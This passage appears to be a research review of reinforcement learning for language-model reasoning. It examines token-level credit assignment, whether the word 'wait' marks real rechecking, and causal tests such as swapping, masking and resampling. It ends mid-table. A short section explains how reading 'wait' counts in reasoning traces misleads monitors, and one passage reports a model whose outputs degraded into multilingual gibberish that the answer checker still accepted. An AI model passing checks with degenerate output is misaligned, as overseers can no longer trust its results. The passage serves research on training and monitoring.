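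EAPO and HAPO directly disagree about failures, and Yeo and colleagues' evidence is stronger. Training only on confident tokens is bound to be slow because their gradients are small, whatever the value of those updates. Yeo and colleagues instead trained on all tokens, changed only the weights, and found differences of 4 to 6 points in two models. HAPO's own improvement doesn't contradict this, because the combination closest to HAPO, extra reward and extra blame at uncertain positions, also beat uniform credit in Yeo and colleagues' test, by 25.4 to 24.5.

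Extra blame on uncertain tokens was not always harmful, however. When Qwen3-8B-Base received uniform reward in successes, blaming uncertain tokens more gave 27.5%, slightly better than the 26.8% from uniform blame. Blaming confident tokens more gave 30.6%.

In the data of both *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* and *ACPO*, failed traces contain more highly uncertain tokens than successful ones. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* treats these tokens as wrong branches to remove, while *ACPO* treats them as the aftermath of an earlier error. Yeo and colleagues restarted traces only from just before each uncertain stretch. Restarting failed traces from just after it as well would show how much the model's chance of success fell during that stretch.

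## Do reasoning habits such as rechecking change, or only the words that announce them?

A model can write "wait" without rechecking anything, or recheck a step without using the word. When training makes "wait" more common, the model may be checking its work more often, announcing more checks, or writing longer answers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these possibilities by tracing the word through the training of 120 open models.

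### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues counted how often each model wrote "wait" while solving MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They treated a model as lacking the word if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. Eighteen reinforcement learning runs started directly from a base model that lacked it. The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters.

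Training raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points, but the word "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 runs. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its base model scored so low partly because of the prompt format. Kou and colleagues left out released models whose published accuracy they couldn't reproduce. With those included, "wait" would be almost absent in 22 of 23 runs.

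Other kinds of training gave very different results:

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that has the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that has the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

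Fine-tuning on reasoning traces trains a model to predict solutions that another reasoning model wrote, so it picks up that model's vocabulary. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, the only model in the second row that didn't adopt "wait" at a comparable rate, opens many sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce words the model samples, however large the credit weight, and this probably explains the first row. Qwen3-14B-Base writes "wait" about 0.03 times per 1,000 tokens, so a batch of 256 traces with 1,000 tokens each would contain it about eight times. The base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B never wrote it in 424,454 tokens.

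General-Reasoner is the exception, and it shows that a very rare word can still become much more common. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000, more than a hundred times higher, and the model mostly used the word to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, whose pre-training included extra synthetic and reasoning data. But when they trained the same base model with their own GRPO recipe, the rate only rose from 0.02 to 0.03, so the recipe may matter too.

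### Rechecking without "wait"

A base model that doesn't write "wait" may still be able to reconsider. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Emergence to Control* that a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reflected on its own work in about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500. In their example, the model lists its steps and begins the eighth with "Reconsider".

They then took traces from a version of the model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, cut them just before a "wait", and had the pretrained model continue them. The pretrained model now reflected in 18.6% of cases, while the fine-tuned model reflects in nearly all of them. Some capacity for reflection evidently predates reinforcement learning, though the pretrained model may partly have been imitating the style of the traces.

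Reflection words can also become rarer while a model improves. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) counted 27 phrases, including "wait", "however", "double-check" and "on second thought", in the answers of two small Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR, using 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem. Accuracy rose by about 12 points for one and 9 for the other, answer length hardly changed, and both models used fewer of the phrases.

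Kim and colleagues also tested the quality of the trained model's answers by fine-tuning the smaller base model on the correct ones. This raised the base model's test accuracy from 62.6% to 74.2%, close to the trained model's 74.8%. Fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers raised it only to 63.4%. The trained model's answers were better for some reason other than a larger number of reflection phrases.

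Kou and colleagues' 18 runs also include the smaller of these trained models. Its base model almost never wrote "wait", so the drop in reflection words that Kim and colleagues measured must come mainly from other phrases on their list. Studies of the same model can therefore report either that reflection words fell or that "wait" stayed absent, depending on which words they count.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B either on 1,209 problems or on one problem repeated throughout training, and counted "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" in its answers to test questions. The words became more frequent with one problem and slightly less frequent with 1,209, yet both versions reached 73.6% accuracy on MATH-500.

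Longer answers may explain part of the increase. The number of these words rose after about 1,250 steps, when the model's answers to its one training problem were also getting longer. Word counts are also harder to interpret for the Qwen3 models that wrote longer answers after training on the top 20% of tokens.

The one-problem runs also show that wording can drift far when only the answer counts. Late in training, the model's solutions to its training problem mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages. The checker still accepted them, and the model's answers to test questions remained readable.

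### When the model already has the word

OLMo-3's developers have released checkpoints from every stage of training, which makes it possible to trace when the model began writing "wait" often. At the pre-training checkpoints that Kou and colleagues measured, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage with more selective data that included reasoning traces, and about five in the finished base model.

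Even after mid-training, the model didn't always recheck its work when it used the word. A panel of annotators judged 15 of 27 sampled uses to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 before mid-training.

Reinforcement learning directly from this base model raised the rate to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900. The released final model averages 12.7. On GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems, the rate rose from 4.6 to 17.1, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the increase.

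The model's use of "wait" also changed during training. The share of occurrences written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma, fell from 89% to 38%. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" nearly doubled as a share of all uses, and sentences that opened with the word shrank from 11.8 to 6.1 words on average. In one problem that the model could solve both before and after training, "wait" appeared 10 times in the base model's solution and 36 times in the final model's, though the final solution was only about a quarter longer. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?" The final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

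This growth doesn't occur in every training run. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe, which had no KL penalty, and the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. In the released run, it had risen to 1.58 times its starting value by the same step. A version of their recipe with a small KL penalty ended close to where it began. Kou and colleagues haven't established which difference between the recipes matters. None of their runs gave extra credit to uncertain or improbable tokens, so the use of "wait" can rise, hold steady or fall without that weighting.

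They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use the word "wait", on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" didn't appear once in more than 3 million tokens. In the same run, "Next," became 4.8 times as common.

One possible explanation is the 3,072-token limit on answers. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers reached it and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter answers. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished answers. The rate still fell from 7.45 to below 0.01, and they conclude that training penalised the word itself. However, the longer limit still cut off 23% of the fine-tuned model's answers, so a weaker pressure towards short answers remained.

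The planted "Wait," disappeared completely during reinforcement learning, while about 12% of the planted "Next," survived. The solutions were otherwise identical, so the planted "Wait," probably had little to do with real rechecking. On average, uniform credit doesn't make a neutral word more or less likely, so the disappearance suggests that "Wait," did some harm, perhaps by starting digressions. With the longer limit, the models ended at 68.2% after planting "Wait," and 66.6% after planting "Next,", so the improvement from reinforcement learning didn't depend on the marker.

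### A test with planted errors

Kou and colleagues give three reasons a revision marker could become more common. The model may have become better at noticing errors and use the word to report them. The word may have become a trigger that starts a recheck whether or not anything is wrong. Or the word may do nothing, and training reinforced it only because it happened to appear in successful solutions. Counting the marker can't distinguish these cases, because the count would rise in all three.

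To learn what the word signals, Kou and colleagues took the beginnings of solutions in which every step was correct and added one arithmetic error to a copy of each. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a marker such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is how often a marker appeared after an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often one appeared after correct steps.

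Two numbers from signal detection theory summarise the result:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the marker is equally common after errors and after correct steps, and a higher value means it separates the two better. The criterion c reflects how readily the marker appears overall, and it falls when the model writes the marker more often after both errors and correct steps.

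These are the results for OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning:

| | "Wait", base | "Wait", final | Any marker, base | Any marker, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an error | 47.1% | 73.7% | about 57% | about 78% |
| After correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% | 34.7% | 37.8% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.24 |

(The hit rates for any marker follow from the published values of d′ and the false-alarm rates.)

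Markers such as "wait" became better at separating errors from correct steps. Before the main experiment, Kou and colleagues had predicted that false alarms would rise but that d′, which measures this separation, would not. The result counts against the idea that the markers are only words, at least for this model. But the markers also appeared more readily, and "wait" now followed a quarter of the error-free beginnings.

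The rate of "wait" per 1,000 tokens grew about 2.5 times, much more than either rate in the test. The test records only whether a marker appears, so "Wait, wait, wait" counts once. Repetition and checks elsewhere in the solution could account for the rest of the growth.

When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the changes were smaller and less consistent. In OLMo-3 Think, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.97 to 0.86, which could be due to chance. The test covers only arithmetic errors, and a model that writes "wait" after an error hasn't necessarily corrected it.

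### A judge that reversed the trend

Counting actual revisions would be a more direct way to measure the habit. Someone has to decide which sentences change an earlier value, reject an earlier statement or restart a derivation, and researchers often leave this to another language model. Kou and colleagues checked two such judges against a panel of ten people with doctoral-level training, who agreed on a label for each of 60 sentences without knowing which checkpoint had produced it. These are the estimated shares of sentences that revise something:

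| Who labelled the sentences | OLMo-3 base | After 1,900 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Reinforcement learning halved the share of revisions according to the first judge's labels but multiplied it according to the human labels. That judge's overall agreement with the human panel was moderate, at 0.64 out of a possible 1, and the judge that got the trend right scored only slightly higher, at 0.71. The first judge's mistakes were mostly in the base model's text, where it marked revisions that the panel didn't.

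The human labels are the best sign that the habit itself changed in this run. Based on these labels, the later share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%, but even 4% is above the base model's 1.3%.

Another experiment by Kou and colleagues also suffered from unreliable judging, so it remains unknown whether training changed how strongly the word "Wait" affects what the model writes next. They inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step and had the model continue. According to the first judge, the base model revised the step 6.7 points more often after "Wait," than after "Next," and the final model 15.3 points more often. But a human check of 40 continuations showed that this judge had found only 27% of the revisions, and an automatic search for changed values did no better.

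### Most rechecks confirm the first answer

Even real rechecks rarely change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They used a language model to find every possible final answer in each trace, and people judged 94% of a sample of these findings correct. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

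More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Sensible checking would partly explain a high rate of confirmation. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, most checks have nothing to correct. It would be more worrying if models often confirmed wrong answers, but the combined figure of 90% doesn't show how often that happened. Kang and colleagues also count everything before the first answer as ordinary reasoning, so their figures leave out cases where a model writes "wait" and corrects a slip mid-calculation.

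They also tested what a model learns from reflective text. They made six versions of a set of correct traces, cut after the first through the sixth possible answer, and fine-tuned two models on each version, always with 28 million tokens. Models trained on traces with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The traces had been chosen because they repeated the right answer more than six times, so they contained few corrections to learn from. Still, reflective text evidently helped the models solve problems before any reflection began.

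Hwang and colleagues distinguish a "wait" that comes before the model has found the answer from one that comes after. They cut each trace at successive points, had the model answer immediately, and measured the probability of the correct answer. In successful traces, this probability usually jumped at some point. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and one after it "recall".

One study compared two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B. s1.1-32B was trained on about 1,000 reasoning traces, and DeepSeek's distilled model on about 800,000. In the text before a very large rise in the probability of the right answer, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about one and a half times as often as DeepSeek's model. But a "wait" from DeepSeek's model was about four times as likely to come shortly before such a rise. Training on about 1,000 traces taught s1.1-32B to write "wait", but apparently not when it is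 useful. The comparison is correlational, so the large rises may have had other causes.

### Rewards that carry no information

A habit can become more common during training even if it doesn't help earn the reward. Kou and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues, first published in 2025, which found that reinforcement learning can amplify what a base model already does even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. One disputed explanation is the uneven effect of clipping.

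Wang, Yang and colleagues found related effects on accuracy when they trained a model on a single problem, about the wind pressure on a sail, and changed the answer that the checker accepted. The table gives the best MATH-500 score from each run. The untrained model scored 36.0%.

| Training signal | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Accepted answer 12.8, nearly exact | 74.8% |
| Accepted answer 4, wrong but sometimes sampled | 57.0% |
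| Accepted answer 929725, never reached | 64.4% |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4% |

If the checker accepts only 929725, every trace fails and the reward provides no training signal. That leaves mainly the entropy bonus in the training objective, which explains why the last two rows are so close. Accepting 4 was worse than giving no usable reward, because the model could learn to produce that wrong answer.

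Much of the improvement may have come from better formatting. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated a meaningless fragment and never gave a final answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues didn't report reflection words for the runs in this table, so we can't tell from them whether rechecking became more common under useless rewards.

Reinforcement learning does not always amplify what the base model does, as results from Kou and colleagues (2026) show. With informative rewards, the word "wait" multiplied under one training recipe, declined slightly under another from the same base model, and vanished in a case where the researchers had planted it. An existing habit can grow, but whether it does seems to depend partly on the recipe and on how useful the habit is.

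### Reading "wait" as a sign of doubt

Some methods for estimating a model's confidence count words of hesitation, and people who monitor reasoning traces for errors may read them in the same way. The injected-error test shows how much such a word is worth. Suppose one step in ten contains an error. With the rates for OLMo-3, these are the chances that a step is wrong:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
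|---|---|---|
| "Wait" follows within two sentences | 21% | 24% |
| No "wait" follows | 6.8% | 3.8% |

In both models, an error is more than twice as likely in a step followed by "wait", but most of those steps are still correct. Training changed what the absence of a "wait" indicates more than what its presence indicates, because steps without one became considerably less likely to contain an error.

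A raw count of markers is much less reliable. A threshold of ten per 1,000 tokens would be twice the base model's average rate but below the final model's. The count also depends on sampling settings. When the temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.6, the final model's rate rose from about 12 to 76.5, and 29% of its answers reached the length limit. Counting each cluster of markers once would at least keep repetition from being mistaken for growing doubt.

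For many models, the absence of "wait" doesn't indicate confidence. The models in Kou and colleagues' 17 runs hardly ever write it, however unsure they are. The word can serve as evidence only after someone has measured how often it follows errors and how often it follows correct steps for that checkpoint. Kou and colleagues planned to test whether monitors calibrated this way remain more reliable during training, but didn't run that comparison.

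### Matched runs with different credit rules

Experiments that compare credit rules, such as those on Lp-Reg and STARE, have mostly counted words. Yeo and colleagues also compared solution strategies, but they didn't measure whether "wait" had become a better sign of an error. Kou and colleagues did measure this, but only in models trained without uncertainty weights. None of these studies compares how revision markers function under uniform and uncertainty-weighted credit in otherwise identical runs.

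The injected-error test would suit such a comparison. It would need a base model that already writes "wait", such as OLMo-3, and several runs per rule, because the recipe alone can change the word's frequency so much. Surprisal weights favour a rare "wait" in solutions that are going well, according to the neutral-token calculation, so they should raise false alarms more than uniform credit does, without a matching gain in d′. Entropy weights lack this bias, so any extra "wait" they produced would more likely reflect the word's usefulness.

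## How can we test whether a reinforced token mattered to the answer?

A word such as "wait" can reliably follow errors without helping the model fix them. To find out whether a token affects the answer, researchers have to change part of a solution and compare the results, or estimate what such a change would do. The methods vary in what they hold fixed, so a positive result means something different for each:

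| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Some tokens, from one model's choice to another's | The model that writes the rest | The swapped choices affect accuracy |
| Masking | The model can't see one token or span | All the other text | The answer relies directly on that text |
| Resampling | Everything after a chosen point | Everything before it | The chance of success differs between points |
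| Learned values | Nothing | The whole trace | A second model predicts that a token changed the chance of success |

### Swapping tokens between two models

Meng and colleagues had the base model write solutions and compared its predictions with the trained model's at every position. Where the two diverged by more than a small threshold, the trained model chose the token. After a set number of swaps, the base model finished the solution alone. They also ran the test in reverse, putting the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions. These are the results on AIME 2024 for two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, counting only swaps that changed the token:

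| Training | Base model with the trained model's tokens | Swaps per solution | Trained model with the base model's tokens | Swaps per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 8.2% → over 25% | 38 (3.9%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% | 29 (5%) |
| DAPO | 8.2% → over 44% | 280 (7.8%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to recover or erase everything SimpleRL had gained. Swapping at random positions barely helped, so the choice of positions matters. Even the first few swaps changed accuracy, because each swap changes the text the model continues from.

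For the same reason, a token can influence the answer without being a decision about the mathematics. Most of the base model's tokens in the reverse test looked reasonable in context. Meng and colleagues point out that two words a reader would consider interchangeable can lead to different solutions.

The way a model picks its tokens can also make a swap test trivial. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had the base model always write its most likely token, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed. This changed 1% to 4% of tokens and reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly on all four model pairs. The match was guaranteed, because these swaps produce the same text the trained model would write by always picking its most likely token.

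Their other comparisons are more informative. When they replaced the same tokens with random alternatives from the base model's top 20, the results were no better than the base model's, though many of those alternatives would have been poor. They also let the trained model choose the token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model on one pair, nearly matched it on another and clearly improved on the base model on the other two. So the base model's uncertainty is a fair guide to where the trained model's choices help.

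### Which positions, and which words

Entropy is not the best guide, however. Huang, Meng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, compared it with divergence and with the signed change in log-probability:

Δ = log π_trained(token) − log π_base(token)

A negative Δ means training made the token less likely. The base model drew each token, and if Δ was below a threshold, the trained model drew a replacement. On AIME 2024, replacing 5% to 11% of tokens, selected by Δ, matched three trained models or came within a point of them. Selecting by divergence took more replacements, selecting by entropy took still more, and random selection did far worse.

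Part of the advantage of Δ is that it depends on which token the base model drew. Suppose the base model gives "So" and "Wait" 50% each, and training changes these to 10% and 90%. If the base model draws "Wait", Δ is +0.59 and the token stays. If it draws "So", Δ is −1.61 and the trained model draws again. Selection by divergence or entropy would use up a replacement in both cases, even when the base model had already drawn the better token.

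The measures also select different words. With about 8% of tokens replaced, entropy most often selected positions where the trained model wrote transition words and other common words, such as "thus", "need" and "can". Divergence and Δ selected more mathematical terms and symbols. Since entropy was also the least efficient way to choose replacements, Huang, Meng and colleagues suggest that the mathematical tokens may contribute more to accuracy. However, the tokens whose probability rose most included "combine", "break" and "simplify" as well as "wait", "think" and "step". Which words appear important therefore depends on whether one counts replacements or looks at the largest increases in probability.

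On some problems, replacing a few of the base model's tokens with the trained model's lowered accuracy, which recovered only with more replacements. The trained model's tokens apparently led the base model into text it couldn't continue coherently.

Swaps from a larger model are harder to interpret. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter base model recovered most of the ability of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model when the larger model chose 8% of the tokens. Those tokens may include calculations that the small model couldn't have done itself.

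### What one opening word can do

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of the gain comes from the first word. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The trained model nearly always began "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's openings varied. These are the average scores over 16 attempts per problem:

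| Who chooses the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% |
| Base model after a forced "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's most likely token wherever the two models' favourites differ | 14.74% |
| The same, with the trained model's favourite at those positions | 18.44% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% |

Forcing the answer to begin with "Alright", a word with no mathematical content, recovered 35% of the gain. The word may work as a cue if it tends to come before careful solutions in the pre-training text. Forcing an opening may also help by discouraging the base model from continuing the chat template instead of solving the problem, as it sometimes did. Trying "Okay" or "Right" instead would show whether the effect is specific to "Alright" or occurs with any conversational opening.

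The result makes it harder to separate the move from its wording. "Alright" is wording in that it states nothing about the problem, but it changes what the model writes next, so training that reinforces such a word isn't necessarily rewarding an accident.

The later swaps added more, 5.2 points after the same opening. Picking the base model's most likely token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of this benefit came from the trained model's choices rather than from reduced randomness. The trained model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per solution, and the base model 0.3 times. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted reflective words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, they couldn't reproduce the benefit of the later swaps. Where the word appears, or what else changes around it, evidently matters more than how often it appears.

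### Using these measures as training weights

If swaps identify the tokens that matter, giving those tokens more credit should improve training. Meng and colleagues tested a version of this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adjusting each token's credit by how much its probability had changed since the previous update. Giving extra credit to the tokens that had changed most raised the average score on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving it to those that had changed least raised the score almost as much, to 44.9%. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the most changed tokens deserved more credit.

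Huang, Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern with token probability. They multiplied each token's advantage by 1 + 0.2(1 − π), where π is the token's probability. This slightly favours low-probability tokens, and it raised the same model's average from 42.1% to 43.8%. Yang and colleagues' damping method, which weights tokens the opposite way, reached 43.1%, though with a different clipping limit.

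These weights are much milder than surprisal weights, which may explain why they succeed with rare tokens where surprisal weighting fails. In the running example, "Wait" at a probability of 0.1 would get a weight of 1.18 and "So" would get 1.02. If the choice makes no difference and the advantage is +1, the expected push on "Wait" is +0.014, compared with +0.198 under surprisal weights.

### Masking part of the reasoning

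Masking can measure a token's influence during training, without needing a finished model for comparison. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* introduces OAR, which replaces one token of a finished solution with a blank padding token and recomputes the probabilities of the final answer. The token's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new answer probabilities. OAR then raises the credit of high-scoring tokens and lowers that of the others, keeping the total credit the same. A version that needs less compute adds slight noise to all the tokens' internal representations and estimates every score with one gradient calculation.

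| Credit weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 51.3 | 57.3 | 1.0× |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | – |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 | 57.9 | – |
| OAR, gradient version | 53.2 | 59.2 | 1.4× |
| OAR, masking | 53.7 | 59.5 | 4.2× |

The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Random weights didn't help, so uneven credit alone isn't enough. Masking needs a separate pass through the model for every token. If these passes weren't batched, training would take 18.7 times as long as with uniform credit. The experiments limited solutions to 1,024 tokens. A 10,000-token trace would need 10,000 passes, each over a much longer text.

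*Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) masks whole spans and gives more credit to those whose removal lowers the probability of the answer. On grade-school problems, this method did better than uniform credit for three models, and reversing the weights hurt performance. Calculations scored higher than phrases such as "Let me think".

Masking leaves the later text in place, which is a serious problem for judging revision markers. Suppose a trace reads "7 × 8 = 54. Wait, 7 × 8 = 56." Hiding "Wait" hardly affects the answer because the corrected product remains in the text, but the model might never have made the correction if it hadn't written that word. A low score for a phrase like "Let me think" therefore doesn't prove that the phrase was useless when the model wrote it. Masking can also overstate a token's importance. Near the end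 of a solution, hiding a number that the model is about to copy may have a large effect even though earlier steps had already determined that number.

The model also rarely sees a blank token in the middle of a solution, so the unnatural text may cause part of the effect. To check the scores, the OAR researchers replaced tokens in 500 solutions with the model's second choice, had the model regenerate the rest, and recorded whether correctness changed. Both versions of OAR found more of the tokens whose replacement changed correctness than entropy did. But a replacement can change the outcome through its wording alone, so this check doesn't separate wording from reasoning either.

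### Resampling from a chosen step

Resampling lets the rest of the solution respond to the change. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) cut a failed solution before a chosen step, generate four new endings and compare their rewards. Only the new text receives credit, because all four endings follow the same beginning. The method also samples four complete solutions for each problem.

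Training with resets at a randomly chosen step did about as well as GRPO. When the model was asked to choose the step by finding its first error, training gave the best results on 7 of 10 benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6 of 10 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. On programming problems, this method reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as GRPO.

It is less clear that the models improved at the kind of problem they trained on. On new olympiad problems, the Qwen model scored 25.5% with self-chosen resets and 25.0% with GRPO, while the untrained model scored 26.0%. The large gains were on science and common-sense questions, and some of these gains varied widely between runs.

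The method depends on finding the error and resetting to a point before it. Using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, Samanta and colleagues found that about half the self-chosen resets on programming problems came too late, leaving the error in the text shared by the new endings. At least one of four new endings succeeded in 16.3% of those cases, compared with 28.7% when the reset came early enough.

Researchers can test a single word by resampling. They keep the earlier text fixed, force "Wait" in one set of continuations and "So" in another, and compare success rates. Small effects require many continuations to measure. If both rates are near 50%, getting the standard error of the difference down to 2.5 points takes about 800 continuations per word. Four continuations can reveal a serious mistake, but not a slight advantage of one connective over another.

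### Predicting the value of each token

A learned value function, such as the second model that PPO trains, avoids most of this sampling. A token's credit is the change in V, the predicted chance of success:

credit = V(text including the token) − V(text before the token)

If the predictions are accurate, a harmless synonym gets no credit or blame, whatever the outcome. A mistake gets blame even if the solution recovers and succeeds, and a useful "Wait" gets credit even if the solution later fails.

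Accurate predictions are hard to learn. To improve them, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, show the value model up to 32 other solutions to the same problem, with their rewards. They checked the predictions against the success rates of eight new continuations from each of nine points in 16 traces. The error fell from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle of a trace and by at least half near the beginning and end.

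They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 sampled solutions. On AIME 2025, GRPO scored 18.96%, while PPO using only changes in the new value model's predictions scored 29.27%. Using an ordinary value model in the same way gave 11.46%, little better than the untrained model's 9.48%. How much token-level credit helps thus depends on the quality of the predictions.

The comparison with GRPO isn't equal in resources, because the value model was first trained on a large collection of earlier solutions. Manvi and colleagues tested only one small policy and kept the value model fixed, and that model's input had to hold many solutions. They also show that if the value model is given the trace's own ending and reward, it predicts the known result at every token, so no token appears to affect the result.

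Value models could also give inaccurate estimates at revision markers. If a value model's prediction doesn't reflect an error until "Wait" appears, the prediction may drop at that word. Training would then penalize the marker for an error made several tokens earlier. Comparing the value model's predictions with resampled success rates just before and after each marker would reveal this.

### Does training change how the model represents errors?

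These tests concern what a model writes, but Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied its internal activations. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions by OLMo-2-1B and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the errors from those activations. They repeated this at 13 checkpoints of RLVR training.

For the main error type, the probes' scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and showed no trend. Another probe, used to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance during the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of errors.

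If this holds more widely, a model could become better at writing "wait" after an error without becoming better at detecting errors, because training would only need to connect the word to a signal that already existed. The injected-error test on OLMo-3, where "wait" became a better sign of errors, is consistent with this. But a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. The study also covers only one small model, whose accuracy rose by just 3.3 points, and its earliest checkpoint comes after 200 training steps, so it could have missed an early change.

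### A proposed experiment

None of these tests varies the wording and the move independently. The following proposal would, first in fixed solutions and then during training.

Researchers would collect several hundred points at which a model that already uses "wait" is about to recheck a step. Half of the preceding text would contain a planted error. At each point they would start the next sentence in four ways and let the model finish the solution:

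| | The model rechecks | The model continues |
|---|---|---|
| With the marker | "Wait, let me recompute that product" | "Wait, next I add the two terms" |
| Without the marker | "I will recompute that product" | "Next I add the two terms" |

The inserted text must not contain the correction, or it would give away part of the answer. People should check a sample of the continuations to confirm that the model rechecks in the left column and continues in the right one. Using several paraphrases per cell, matched for length and probability under the model, would guard against one awkward phrase skewing the result.

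Suppose the success rates were 60% and 36% in the top row and 58% and 35% in the bottom row. Rechecking would then add 23.5 percentage points on average, and the marker only 1.5. If the marker helped only when the model rechecked, it would be part of how the model rechecks. If it helped equally whether or not the model rechecked, it would be acting as a general cue, as "Alright" may do. With 200 points and 64 continuations per cell, random sampling would give each average effect a standard error of about half a percentage point, before allowing for differences between problems.

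The four-way test would first confirm that "Wait" and "Hmm" work equally well. The training stage would then begin by fine-tuning one copy of the model to open its rechecks with "Wait" 90% of the time and "Hmm" 10% of the time, with otherwise identical text. A second copy would learn the reverse proportions, to separate the effect of rarity from any effect of the word itself.

Both copies would then go through separate training runs with uniform, entropy, surprisal and causal credit, using the same problems, clipping rules and answer limits. Another set of runs would shuffle the surprisal weights among the tokens of each trace, to test whether uneven credit alone has an effect. Each credit rule would need several runs, because a word's share can drift by chance.

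The causal rule should use the signed change in the chance of success as the token's whole credit. Multiplying the usual advantage by the *size* of the change could still reward a word that makes success less likely. In the earlier example, where "So" leads to success 80% of the time and "Wait" only 55%, the changes are +0.025 and −0.225. Weighting by size alone gives "Wait" a small positive push, as surprisal weights do, while using the signed changes pushes it down.

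Two measurements would separate the move from its wording. The total number of rechecks, whatever word opens them, would show whether training reinforced the move. The rare word's share of those rechecks would show whether it reinforced the wording:

| Credit rule | Expected share of the rare word |
|---|---|
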